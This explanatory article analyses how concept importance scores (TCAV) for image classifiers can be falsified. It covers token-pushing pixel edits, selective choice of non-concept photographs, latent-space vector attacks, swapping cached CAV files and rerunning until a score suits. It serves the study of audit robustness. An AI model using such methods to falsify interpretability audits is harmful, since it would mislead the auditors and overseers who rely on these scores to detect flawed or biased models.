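# Adversarial manipulation and robustness of concept-based importance scores

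## How a concept importance score is computed and where it can be tampered with

A concept importance score measures how much a human-named property, such as "striped" or "red", matters to a trained neural network's decisions. Such scores belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex machine learning models understandable to people. The best-known method for computing them is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Researchers have applied TCAV to tables, text and a chess engine, but nearly everything they know about tampering with its results comes from image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

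An analyst might want to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The network turns pixel values into class scores through thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers, so the analyst can't simply look up the entry for stripes. An older kind of explanation, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most affect the result, but a highlighted flank could mean stripes, the animal's outline or the colour of its coat. Kim and colleagues showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked whether the picture or a caption inside it mattered more to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

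A concept score is a single number, and it can be awkward for the model's owner. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used classifier. They also found that, in a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign doctors associate with a more severe grade influenced predictions of a mild one. Findings like these make the scores attractive to auditors but also give other people a reason to falsify them.

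### From example images to a score

The analyst starts by collecting two sets of pictures. The concept examples illustrate the concept, which for stripes might mean pictures of striped fabrics, walls and animals. The non-concept examples, usually random photographs, provide the contrast. Neither set has to be large. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine for one of their tests, and a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, has about 50, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

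The next step is to choose a layer. A neural network processes a picture in stages, and the numbers that one stage passes to the next are that layer's activations. The function $f_\ell$ turns a picture $x$ into its list of activations $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and the function $h_{\ell,k}$, which is the rest of the network, turns those activations into the output for class $k$ (here, "zebra"). Each picture is then a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and the two sets of pictures form two clouds of points.

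A linear classifier then looks for the flat boundary that best separates the clouds. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some analysts skip the classifier and subtract one cloud's average from the other's:

$$v_C=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}f_\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}f_\ell(x),$$

where $P$ holds the concept examples and $N$ the non-concept examples. The separation is rarely perfect: Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%. High accuracy suggests that the layer encodes the concept somewhere. Whether the network makes any use of it for zebras is a separate question, and the remaining steps address it.

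For each class image, meaning each picture of a zebra in the analyst's collection, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the layer's activations. The gradient lists how fast the output would rise if each activation rose a little. Its dot product with the CAV is the sensitivity:

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v_C .$$

In a toy layer with only two activations, a gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a CAV of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ give a sensitivity of $1.2-0.8=0.4$. Moving the activations 0.01 in the "striped" direction would therefore raise the zebra output by about 0.004. A positive sensitivity means that, for this picture and at this layer, slightly more stripedness makes "zebra" more likely. This holds only for very small steps, so the sensitivity can't be used to predict how the network would respond to a zebra with no stripes.

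The last operation condenses all the sensitivities into one number. Kim and colleagues count signs. With $X_k$ for the set of class images, the sign-count score is

$$\text{sign-count}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_C(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

the share of class images whose sensitivity is positive. Values near 1 indicate that the concept pushes towards the class, values near 0 that it pushes away (or does nothing at all, since a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one), and values near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, describe a magnitude score instead, which is the plain average:

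$$\text{magnitude}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}S_C(x).$$

The sign-count and magnitude scores can contradict each other. In a made-up example, 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a sensitivity to stripes of +0.01 and the other ten have a sensitivity of −1. The sign-count score is 0.90, which appears to be strong evidence that stripes push the model toward "zebra". The magnitude score is −0.091, because the ten large negative values outweigh the 90 small positive ones. Counting signs ignores the size of each effect, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one, while averaging includes the size but allows a few unusual images to determine the result.

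The word "magnitude" is ambiguous. Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, according to its *Concept-based Interpretability* documentation. On the invented numbers above, this gives 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that positive and negative sensitivities cancel out. Brown and Kvinge describe the average but ran their experiments with Captum's implementation, so it is somewhat unclear which formula produced their published numbers.

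Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a set with nothing in common. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of non-concept examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the score expected by chance. Another common form of the test compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained on randomly chosen pictures. At one layer of the GoogLeNet classifier, for example, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed the test.

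There is also some evidence that the score tracks what a network does when nobody is interfering. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions inside the images, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on images without captions to estimate whether it relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed these estimates. The test was modest, with four small networks and two kinds of concept, but it is enough to treat the score as a real measurement that an attacker would have to corrupt.

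### Four inputs and the people who can reach them

Brown and Kvinge offer a compact way to see where corruption could enter. They treat any concept method as a function of four arguments:

$$\text{output}=T(\text{model},\ \text{concept examples},\ \text{non-concept examples},\ \text{interpretation input}).$$

The output is what the analyst reads. For TCAV, the interpretation input is the set of class images and the output is the score. These terms are general because other methods may, for example, explain a single neuron and return a picture. Anyone who can alter one of the four arguments can in principle alter the result, even if the other three are sound.

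The people involved in an audit have quite different levels of access. The table assumes an ordinary arrangement in which a company builds a classifier, an auditor examines it, and the concept examples come from a collection that many analysts share.

| Input | Developer | Supplier of a shared concept set | Auditor | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, by retraining or editing it | No | Normally can only run or read it | Only through a breach or poisoned training data |
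| Concept examples | If the developer provides them | Yes, for every later user | Yes, by selecting or editing them | If the analyst gathers them from the open web |
| Non-concept examples | If they come from the developer's training data | If they ship with the concept set | Yes, by selecting or editing them | If the analyst gathers them from the open web |
| Class images | If the developer hands over the test pictures | No | Yes, by selecting or editing them | If they include pictures that users submitted |

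The developer has the most access, because normally nobody else can change the model. In a cooperative audit, the developer may also supply many of the other inputs to the score, including the random non-concept examples, which often come from the training data. An outsider can tamper with the score if the analyst collects pictures from a search engine, as Kim and colleagues did with 30 pictures, and the outsider can get suitable pictures into the results.

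Brown and Kvinge regard the concept examples as a single point of failure. A concept set is small, stored centrally and used repeatedly, so an attacker who alters forty pictures of stripes distorts every later answer about stripes, while altering one picture of a zebra distorts only the explanation of that picture. Brown and Kvinge's own attack, token pushing, makes slight changes to the concept pictures. The attacker must be able to write to the files and also predict how the network will represent the altered pictures internally, which Brown and Kvinge assume is done with a copy of the model or a substitute for it. A supplier of concept sets who has never seen the audited model is therefore in a weaker position than the table alone suggests.

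Brown and Kvinge left attacks on the other three inputs to later work. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that the CAV can depend heavily on the non-concept examples, whose choice is "rather arbitrary". In the difference-of-means formula, $N$ carries as much weight as $P$. Using a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 images, they manipulate the CAV in activation space so that the sensitivities of chosen classes take the sign the attacker wants. They present this as a worst case. It shows that harmful vectors exist, but whether someone could produce one by supplying a plausible set of random photographs is still an open question.

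The four-part function leaves out some of the analyst's choices, such as the layer and the type of linear classifier, which can change the result even when the images stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues show that a concept's vectors at different layers need not have the same effect on the model, and that a vector labelled "striped" may also carry a related concept such as a colour. Re-examining a published use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis, they found that entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable and that the choice of non-concept examples substantially changed what a vector meant. These problems can mislead an honest analyst, and a dishonest one can deliberately choose the layer and non-concept examples that give a convenient result.

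The score can also be tampered with through the software's saved files. Captum saves each CAV to disk and reloads it on the next run unless the analyst requests a new fit. It files the vector under the model's identifier, the concepts' numbers and the layer's name, none of which depends on the content of the pictures. Somebody with write access to the folder could therefore replace the vector without changing any of the four inputs. Reloading can also mislead an analyst who replaces a suspect set of pictures but keeps the old concept number, because Captum then returns the old vector.

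### Instability, noise and manipulation

Papers on concept scores use "lack of robustness" for several different problems, and the remedies do not carry over from one to another.

Scores can vary between runs even without tampering, because each run draws new non-concept examples. In Wenkmann and Garreau's illustration, the same network and concept score 0.7 in one run, which suggests that stripes favour the class, and 0.5 in the next, which suggests that stripes have no consistent effect. To see whether more data would help, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of non-concept examples, $N$, from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated this ten times. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as $1/N$ for image, tabular, text and combined image-text models, but the variance of the sign-count score stayed about the same in most settings. They attribute this largely to class images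 whose sensitivity is close to zero, since a tiny shift in the CAV still flips the sign of that sensitivity, however precise the CAV becomes.

One paper recommends averaging the score over several runs, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as roughly half a vote, and uses all the available pictures for one CAV. The two papers divide the pictures differently, but both attribute the variance to the vote's jump at zero.

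To test random rather than adversarial changes to the concept examples, Brown and Kvinge added Gaussian noise to pictures of stripes and recomputed the magnitude score for zebras at four layers of the InceptionV1 classifier. The score dropped from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer and from 0.69 to 0.61 at another, while the changes at the other two were within the margin of error. Brown and Kvinge take this as a sign that concept methods are brittle even without an adversary. On these figures, that seems right for one layer but rather strong as a general description of TCAV.

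The usual statistical safeguard gives little protection against an attacker who chooses a disturbance for its effect on the score. The 500 repetitions draw new non-concept examples each time but reuse the concept examples. If an attacker has altered the concept examples, the alteration affects every repetition, and averaging the scores reduces the variation between runs without removing that effect. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between runs as the mark of a meaningful concept, but a competent attack on the concept examples would also produce it. Brown and Kvinge computed their attacked scores with 70 separate sets of non-concept examples to check that the attack's effect did not depend on a favorable set.

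Variation between runs also makes it possible to manipulate the reported score. If honest runs give scores between 0.5 and 0.7, an analyst with an interest in the outcome can rerun the method until it produces a suitable score and report only that one. A more stable score would prevent this, but it would do little to stop an attacker who edits the pictures.

An attacker may want to make an irrelevant concept look important, or to make a concept the model relies on look unimportant. In Brown and Kvinge's title example, altered pictures of corgis make "corgi" appear to matter when a classifier recognises honeycombs. An example of the second goal is making stripes seem to play no part in recognising zebras. Brown and Kvinge pursue the corgi result with a targeted attack, which makes one concept's score resemble that of another chosen concept, and the zebra result with an untargeted attack, which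 only tries to make the score wrong. An attacker could also use a targeted attack to hide a concept, by making it resemble an irrelevant one.

Attackers with different goals would want to distort the scores in different ways. Brown and Kvinge imagine a saboteur who wants people to distrust a sound stop-sign detector and so makes "red" look irrelevant or "blue sky" look essential. A developer with something to hide would instead want to make a flawed model look sound, for example by removing "female" from the explanation of "apron", or by making a medical model seem to rely on a proper diagnostic sign that it ignores.

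The shift can be large. In a case study from *GCAV* (2025), a paper on making concept vectors consistent across layers, a targeted attack altered pictures of dots so that their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet moved towards those of stripes. The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52, which indicates almost no effect, to 0.96.

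## Mathematical analysis: why a small change can move the score

The score rose from 0.52 to 0.96 after slight changes to some pictures of dots, and part of the explanation is geometric. The sign of a sensitivity depends only on the angle between the CAV and the class gradient, and it changes when that angle passes 90 degrees. If many gradients are nearly perpendicular to the CAV, a small turn of the CAV can change many signs at once and so move the score sharply.

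### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and the analyst computes the CAV as a difference of means. The non-concept examples average (0, 0) and the concept examples average (3, 0), so the CAV is (3, 0). The analyst has five class images with the following gradients.

| Class gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (3, 0) | Sensitivity, CAV (2.5, −0.6) | Turn of the original CAV that changes the sign |
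|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 11.3° clockwise |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.9 | 0.15 | 16.7° clockwise |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.3 | −0.35 | 5.7° clockwise |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.65 | 26.6° clockwise |
| (−0.1, 1) | −0.3 | −0.85 | 5.7° anticlockwise |

With the original CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the sign-count score is 0.8. The magnitude score is 0.6. An analyst would conclude that the concept favours the class.

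An attacker now alters the concept examples so that their mean moves to (2.5, −0.6). This turns the CAV by about 13.5 degrees. Two votes change, the sign-count score drops to 0.4, and the magnitude score drops to −0.1. Both scores now suggest that the concept counts slightly against the class, although the model and the class images have not changed.

The attacker could also have left the concept examples alone and moved the non-concept mean to (0.5, 0.6). Subtracting (0.5, 0.6) from (3, 0) gives (2.5, −0.6) again, so the third column stays the same and nobody could tell from the score which set the attacker had changed.

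Most of the change in the score comes from the second component. Every gradient has a 1 there, so the class output responds strongly to the second activation, but this had no effect on the score as long as the CAV lay along the first axis. The attacker only had to mix in a little of something else that matters to the class, leaving the concept pictures almost as typical of the concept as before. The addition need not be visible, since a network can have large gradients along directions in which real pictures hardly vary.

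The sign-count and magnitude scores respond differently to such a move. The magnitude score is the dot product of the CAV with the average gradient, here (0.2, 1), so it changes in proportion to the shift. The sign-count score stays at 0.8 until the CAV has turned 5.7 degrees clockwise, then falls to 0.6 in one step. With these gradients, it is easier to exaggerate the concept than to hide it. Raising the sign-count score to 1 takes a turn of just over 5.7 degrees anticlockwise, which the attacker can produce by moving one mean about 0.3 units, while lowering it to 0 takes a turn of 26.6 degrees and a move of about 1.3 units. Another set of gradients could reverse this.

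### Real layers have many more directions

The shortest move of either mean that reverses a single class image's vote is parallel to that image's gradient. Its length is $|\cos\theta|$ times the distance between the two means, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the CAV. For the gradient (0.1, 1) in the table, the move is about a tenth of that distance.

The share can be much smaller in a real layer. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, and 1,049,600 in the last layer of a more recent model. Two unrelated directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 for the ResNet50 layer. If an image's class gradient were unrelated to the CAV, moving one mean by 0.3% of the distance between the means could change whether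 that image counts toward the score. Changing this for 100 images whose gradients were unrelated to each other would take a move about ten times as long, or only 3% of the distance.

The same arithmetic explains why the effect of random noise is not a reliable measure of what an attacker can do. An attacker who knows the gradient can point the entire shift along it. In a space with 100,352 dimensions, only about 0.3% of a random shift points along any given gradient, so a random shift would have to be roughly as long as the distance between the means to have the same effect.

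These estimates assume that the gradients and the CAV are unrelated. That assumption is probably wrong for a concept the network relies on, because the network's gradients should then have a clear component along the CAV. The scores of concepts with little true influence are therefore likely to be the easiest to falsify. The geometry also leaves out how much the pixels must change to move the activations by a given amount. That depends on the network's earlier layers and can only be determined by experiment.

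### The CAV as a random vector

An honest analyst also moves the means by drawing a different sample of pictures. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) treat both sets of pictures as random draws, so the CAV is a random vector whose average and spread they can calculate. Let $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ be the mean and covariance of the non-concept activations, $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ those of the concept activations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of examples. The covariance describes how widely the activations spread in each direction.

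They begin with PatternCAV, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, introduced to describe the direction of a concept more accurately than a classifier does. For pictures that either have the concept or lack it, PatternCAV is the difference of means. Its average and covariance are

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{\text{pat}}]=\mu_2-\mu_1,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(w_{\text{pat}})=\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}.$$

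Sample size appears only in the second formula, so collecting more pictures makes the CAV less variable but does not correct a mean that somebody has shifted.

The covariance also indicates how hard an attack would be to detect. Suppose that in the worked example both sets contain 30 pictures and have a standard deviation of 3 along the second axis. The second component of the CAV then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9/30+9/30}\approx0.77$, so the attacker's shift of 0.6 is well within sampling variation. With 300 pictures in each set, the standard deviation falls to 0.24 and the shift becomes unusual, but only someone who knows the mean without the attack could recognize this. TCAV's repeated runs use the same concept examples, so they show the variation from $\Sigma_1/n_1$ but not from $\Sigma_2/n_2$.

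FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues designed to save computing time, subtracts the mean of all the pictures from the concept mean. Schnoor and colleagues prove that for sets of equal size this gives exactly half of PatternCAV, with the same direction and a quarter of the covariance. In fact the direction is the same whatever the sizes of the sets, since a little algebra gives

$$w_{\text{fast}}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\,w_{\text{pat}}.$$

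The two methods' CAVs differ only by a positive factor, which is one half when the sizes are equal. The methods therefore always produce the same sign-count score, and an attack that turns one CAV turns the other by the same angle. The magnitude score depends on the vector's length, so it would be halved in the balanced case, but Schmalwasser and colleagues scale their vector to length 1, which removes the factor.

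### What carries over to trained classifiers

Many analysts obtain the CAV from a classifier, so it matters whether the geometry of the two means still applies. Schnoor and colleagues show that it does for one kind of classifier, ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 (concept) and −1 (non-concept) while penalising long weight vectors. If the columns of $X$ are the activations of all $n$ pictures, $y$ lists their labels and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then

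$$w_{\text{ridge}}=\left(\frac{1}{n}XX^{\top}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\frac{Xy}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first term in the brackets corrects for how the activations vary together. When $\lambda$ is much larger than this term, the inverse is close to $1/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{n}$ then gives the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the non-concept activations, divided by $n$. For sets of equal size, this is half of PatternCAV.

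The equal sizes matter here because, with 30 concept and 300 non-concept examples, the same approximation gives the non-concept mean ten times the weight of the concept mean, unless the software first centres the data. An unbalanced analysis could therefore be particularly sensitive to the choice of non-concept examples.

To support the link, Schnoor and colleagues report that heavily penalised ridge regression classifies synthetic data about as accurately as PatternCAV and FastCAV. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because two vectors can separate the same pictures equally well but point in different directions.

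Wenkmann and Garreau study logistic regression, another common choice, with a fixed concept set and a number of non-concept examples that grows towards infinity. Under their assumptions, the fitted probability of "concept" shrinks towards zero, even for the concept examples themselves. Each concept example then has equal weight in the fit, so the concept set affects the limiting CAV only through its mean. The limit also depends on the distribution of the non-concept examples. Analysts rarely have a near-infinite number of non-concept examples, but the result suggests that moving a mean is a sensible way to attack a trained classifier as well.

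A classifier can increase or reduce the effect of the attacker's shift on the CAV. Fisher's linear discriminant multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-set covariance, so it gives more weight to directions in which the pictures vary little. If the variance in the worked example is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the shift that turned the difference of means by 13.5 degrees turns the CAV by about 65 degrees, and the sign-count score falls from 0.8 to 0. If the variances are swapped, the CAV turns by only 1.5 degrees and the score stays at 0.8. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the discriminant points in the same direction as FastCAV when the variance is equal in all directions. They extend the argument to the support vector machine, the default classifier in the original TCAV software, under assumptions they call strong.

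The spread of the activations can skew a classifier even when the means stay the same. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional model that was insensitive to a concept by design, then added noise along a line that they rotated through 180 degrees. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, but the sensitivity from a support vector machine rose and fell with the direction of the noise, even though the model never changed.

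The difference of means has this advantage only if the noise is the same in both sets and so cancels out. An attacker who selects the non-concept examples can make an unrelated feature more common in one set than in the other, and the difference of means will then include that feature.

### Why the usual checks miss a shifted mean

Analysts often check a CAV by how accurately it separates the two sets. Schnoor and colleagues calculate this accuracy by projecting the activations of each set onto the CAV and treating the results as two bell curves, whose overlap is the error rate. The predicted curves closely matched the actual distributions for the concept "blue" at several layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Applied to the worked example, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the method gives an accuracy of 93% before the attack and 90% after. That drop is too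 small to justify rejecting the CAV, even though the attack has halved the sign-count score.

Using more pictures can even make things worse. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one class image as normally distributed, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. The probability of a positive vote is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,m}{\sigma}\right),$$

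where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $m=0$ the vote is a coin toss for every $N$, which is the instability that this group and Wenkmann and Garreau describe. An attacker changes $m$ itself. If the attack makes $m$ equal to $-0.05\sigma$, a positive vote has a probability of 31% with 100 examples and 0.6% with 2,500. The larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. Smoothing the votes doesn't solve this problem, since the smooth score is computed from the same shifted sensitivities.

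### An attack on the vector itself

The non-concept mean helps set the direction of the average CAV, which is why Schnoor and colleagues warn about the choice of non-concept examples. Their definition allows any inputs without the concept, including pure noise, which they used in the "blue" experiment. The resulting CAV points from noise towards the blue examples, so it presumably captures much of what distinguishes those examples from noise, as well as their colour.

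They then present an attack. For each class $k$ the attacker picks a sign $s_k$ to avoid. Choosing $+1$ means that the attacker wants negative sensitivities and a score near 0, and choosing $-1$ means the opposite. The attacker looks for a vector $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\!\left[s_k\,x_i^{(k)}\!\cdot w>0\right],$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the activation vector of the $i$-th image of class $k$. The sum counts the images that are still on the unwanted side. A count is flat almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no hint about where to go next, so Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no function with the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

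The demonstration uses ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images, at one convolutional layer in the middle of the network. Histograms for two choices of signs show that the sensitivities of three classes shift as the attack changes the CAV, and the sign-count scores change with them.

The printed objective doesn't match the plotted quantity. It multiplies $w$ by the activations of the class images, which tests whether an image lies on the concept side of a boundary, whereas sensitivity multiplies $w$ by the gradient. In the worked example, a class image with activations (2, 1) and gradient (0.2, 1) has a product of 4.4 with the altered CAV but a sensitivity of −0.1. The difference is largest when the rest of the network is linear, because all images of a class then have the same gradient and the sign-count score can only be 0 or 1, however much the activations differ. Schnoor and colleagues may have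 optimised the gradients and reused the symbol for activations. With gradients in place of $x_i^{(k)}$, the objective would count the same signs as the score. It is unclear from the paper which version they ran.

The paper also states no limit on how far $w$ may move from the honest CAV. Without a limit, success is close to guaranteed. If a layer has at least as many activations as there are class images, and no gradient is a linear combination of the others, some vector gives every image whatever sign the attacker wants. The angle between that vector and the honest CAV, or the attack's success rate under a fixed limit, would be more informative than the existence of a harmful vector, but Schnoor and colleagues report neither.

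The attack also adds little to the formula's evidence that non-concept examples matter. It operates entirely in latent space, meaning on the activations, and its objective includes neither the concept examples nor the non-concept examples.

### From a vector to a set of photographs

To carry out the latent-space attack in practice, an attacker would need real images with the right average activations. If the CAV is a difference of means, the attacker can point it along $w$ by moving the non-concept mean to $\mu_2-c\,w$. Any positive $c$ works because the sign-count score depends only on the CAV's direction. In the worked example, both (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.72) are suitable targets.

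The attacker might achieve the same result without editing any photographs, by selecting which ones to use as non-concept examples. Suppose that most of the available photographs average (0, 0), but that one type, perhaps those taken outdoors, averages (1.25, 1.5). If 40% of the non-concept examples are of that type, their mean is (0.5, 0.6) and the sign-count score falls to 0.4. Unlike the latent-space attack, selection can only produce averages of photographs that exist.

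For the magnitude score, the best selection is easy to find. The score is the average gradient's dot product with the concept mean, minus its dot product with the non-concept mean. An attacker who knows the average gradient can calculate its dot product with the activations of each candidate non-concept photograph, then keep the photographs with the highest values to lower the score or those with the lowest values to raise it. If the values are normally distributed, keeping the top tenth raises their mean by about 1.75 standard deviations. By comparison, the mean of a random sample of 30 photographs typically differs from the true mean by 0.18 standard deviations. Discarding only the lower half shifts the mean by 0.8 standard deviations, more than four times that sampling error. Schnoor and colleagues did not try this, and whether the shift would be large enough to reverse a real score depends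 on the network and the concept.

The developer is the obvious person to attempt to bias the collection of non-concept examples. Repeated TCAV runs would not expose the bias, because each run would draw from the same collection. A comparison with random CAVs could also miss it. If both sets of examples used to train a random CAV come from that collection, the bias cancels out, so the random scores scatter as usual and the manipulated score still appears significant. Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure, but on this analysis the non-concept examples are a second one.

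An auditor might notice the manipulation by looking at the selected photographs. The attacker sorts by a quantity that is roughly a linear approximation of the class output, so the selected photographs may show things associated with zebras, such as grassland or horses. This pattern would be easier to notice if the attacker kept a tenth of the photographs than if they kept half. An auditor who collects the non-concept examples independently prevents the attacker from selecting them, but still has to choose a source. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues showing that CAVs for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when learned from different collections of pictures.

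## Experiments that alter the concept examples

Editing photographs gives an attacker more freedom than only selecting them. Brown and Kvinge measured how far small edits to the concept examples can move a concept score. Theirs is the main experimental study of this kind of tampering. They first posted it in October 2021, revised it in July 2022, and presented it at workshops at ICML 2022 and CVPR 2023. The numbers below come from the 2023 version.

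### How token pushing works

The attack gets its name from "tokens", Brown and Kvinge's word for the concept examples. The attacker chooses a destination in activation space and edits each concept picture so that its activations move towards that point. In the untargeted version, the destination is the centroid, or average, of the activations of pictures unrelated to the concept. Brown and Kvinge's unrelated pictures were 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. If $\mu_U$ is their centroid and $x_i$ is a concept picture, the attacker looks for the pixel change

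$$\delta_i=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \big\|f_\ell(x_i+\delta)-\mu_U\big\| .$$

The condition on $\delta$ means no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, which they set to 8/255. Digital pictures store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces $\mu_U$ with $\mu_{C'}$, the centroid of pictures of another concept. Token pushing produces picture files, whereas the attack by Schnoor and colleagues changes the vector directly.

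Brown and Kvinge find the pixel change with projected gradient descent, a standard method for constructing adversarial attacks. The network's gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the activations closer to the destination. In each of 20 steps, they adjust the pixels slightly in that direction and trim any change that exceeds the limit.

Small edits can have a large effect because a picture contains so many pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528. As with shifts of the activations, random changes mostly cancel out, whereas changes that follow the gradient all push the same way. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed and the network responds linearly, following the gradient moves an activation about 300 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. This is only a rough guide, because real networks aren't linear.

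The difference-of-means formula gives an idea of what the push does to the CAV. Suppose that all the concept examples travel a fraction $t$ of the way to the destination in a straight line. After a targeted attack, the new CAV is

$$\hat v=(1-t)\,v_C+t\,v_{C'},$$

a blend of the honest CAVs of the attacked concept and the target concept. To take invented numbers, suppose pictures of honeycombs have an average sensitivity of 0 to "corgi" and 0.8 to "honeycombed". Covering 30% of the distance then gives "corgi" a magnitude score of 0.24. The sign-count score may rise much faster, since sensitivities near zero take the sign of whatever the attacker mixes in.

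By the same reasoning, the untargeted attack should be rather weak. Random photographs have about the same mean as the non-concept examples, so their own CAV is close to zero and the formula reduces to $\hat v=(1-t)\,v_C$, which shortens the CAV without changing its direction. The plain average of the sensitivities would shrink in proportion, while the sign-count score would stay the same until the concept examples came so close to the centroid that chance differences decided the CAV's direction. A stronger effect would have to come from things the formula ignores, namely that edits of at most 8/255 can't move the activations along an exact straight line and that a trained classifier can pick up any difference the edits leave behind.

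The attacker's objective doesn't use a class, the class images or the formula for the score. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which concept method the analyst uses, as long as the method fits a linear boundary to the activations, as nearly all of them do. With the same pixel limit, an attack designed for a single class, such as zebras, would probably be stronger against that class. The most efficient way to falsify the score for one class is to push along that class's gradient, which token pushing doesn't do.

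### Making stripes look irrelevant

For the untargeted attack, Brown and Kvinge paired concepts with classes they should obviously matter for: stripes with zebras, a honeycombed texture with honeycombs, and scales with four kinds of snake. The network was InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet, and the attacker had an exact copy of it. They drew the stripe images in random sets of 40 from the Describable Textures Dataset, a public collection of texture photographs. For contrast, they drew 70 non-overlapping sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs, which gave 70 scores for each combination of attacked layer and analysed layer.

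The table gives the magnitude scores of stripes for zebras. The columns correspond to the layers at which the analyst computes the score, ordered from the input towards the output.

| Stripe pictures used | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at "logit" | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
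| Attack aimed at mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Attack aimed at mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4c | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

When the attacker targeted the same layer that the analyst examined, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.29 at mixed3a, from 0.90 to 0.39 at mixed3b, from 0.66 to 0.32 at mixed4a, and from 0.68 to 0.42 at mixed4b. The margins of error for the attacked scores range from 0.02 to 0.11, so none of these drops is due to chance. Brown and Kvinge do not explain the "logit" row, which presumably refers to an attack on the network's final output.

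An attacker doesn't have to guess which layer the analyst will choose. In all four columns, an attack aimed at some other layer lowered the score more than the attack aimed at the analysed layer, and in three of them the difference exceeds the margins of error. This may be partly because the edits move activations at the targeted layer towards the centroid, which partly shortens the CAV instead of turning it. At other layers, the same edits don't necessarily move activations towards the centroid, so they may turn the CAV more. Brown and Kvinge did not measure the angle between the original and attacked CAVs, which would have tested this explanation.

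The meaning of the attacked scores depends on whether they are the plain average of the sensitivities, which Brown and Kvinge describe, or the positive share, which Captum calculates. If the table shows averages, stripes still count towards "zebra" after every attack, though less than before. If it shows positive shares, 0.5 is the neutral point and all 28 attacked scores lie below it, so stripes appear to count against "zebra". A share can't be negative, so scores above zero would not be evidence that stripes still count towards "zebra".

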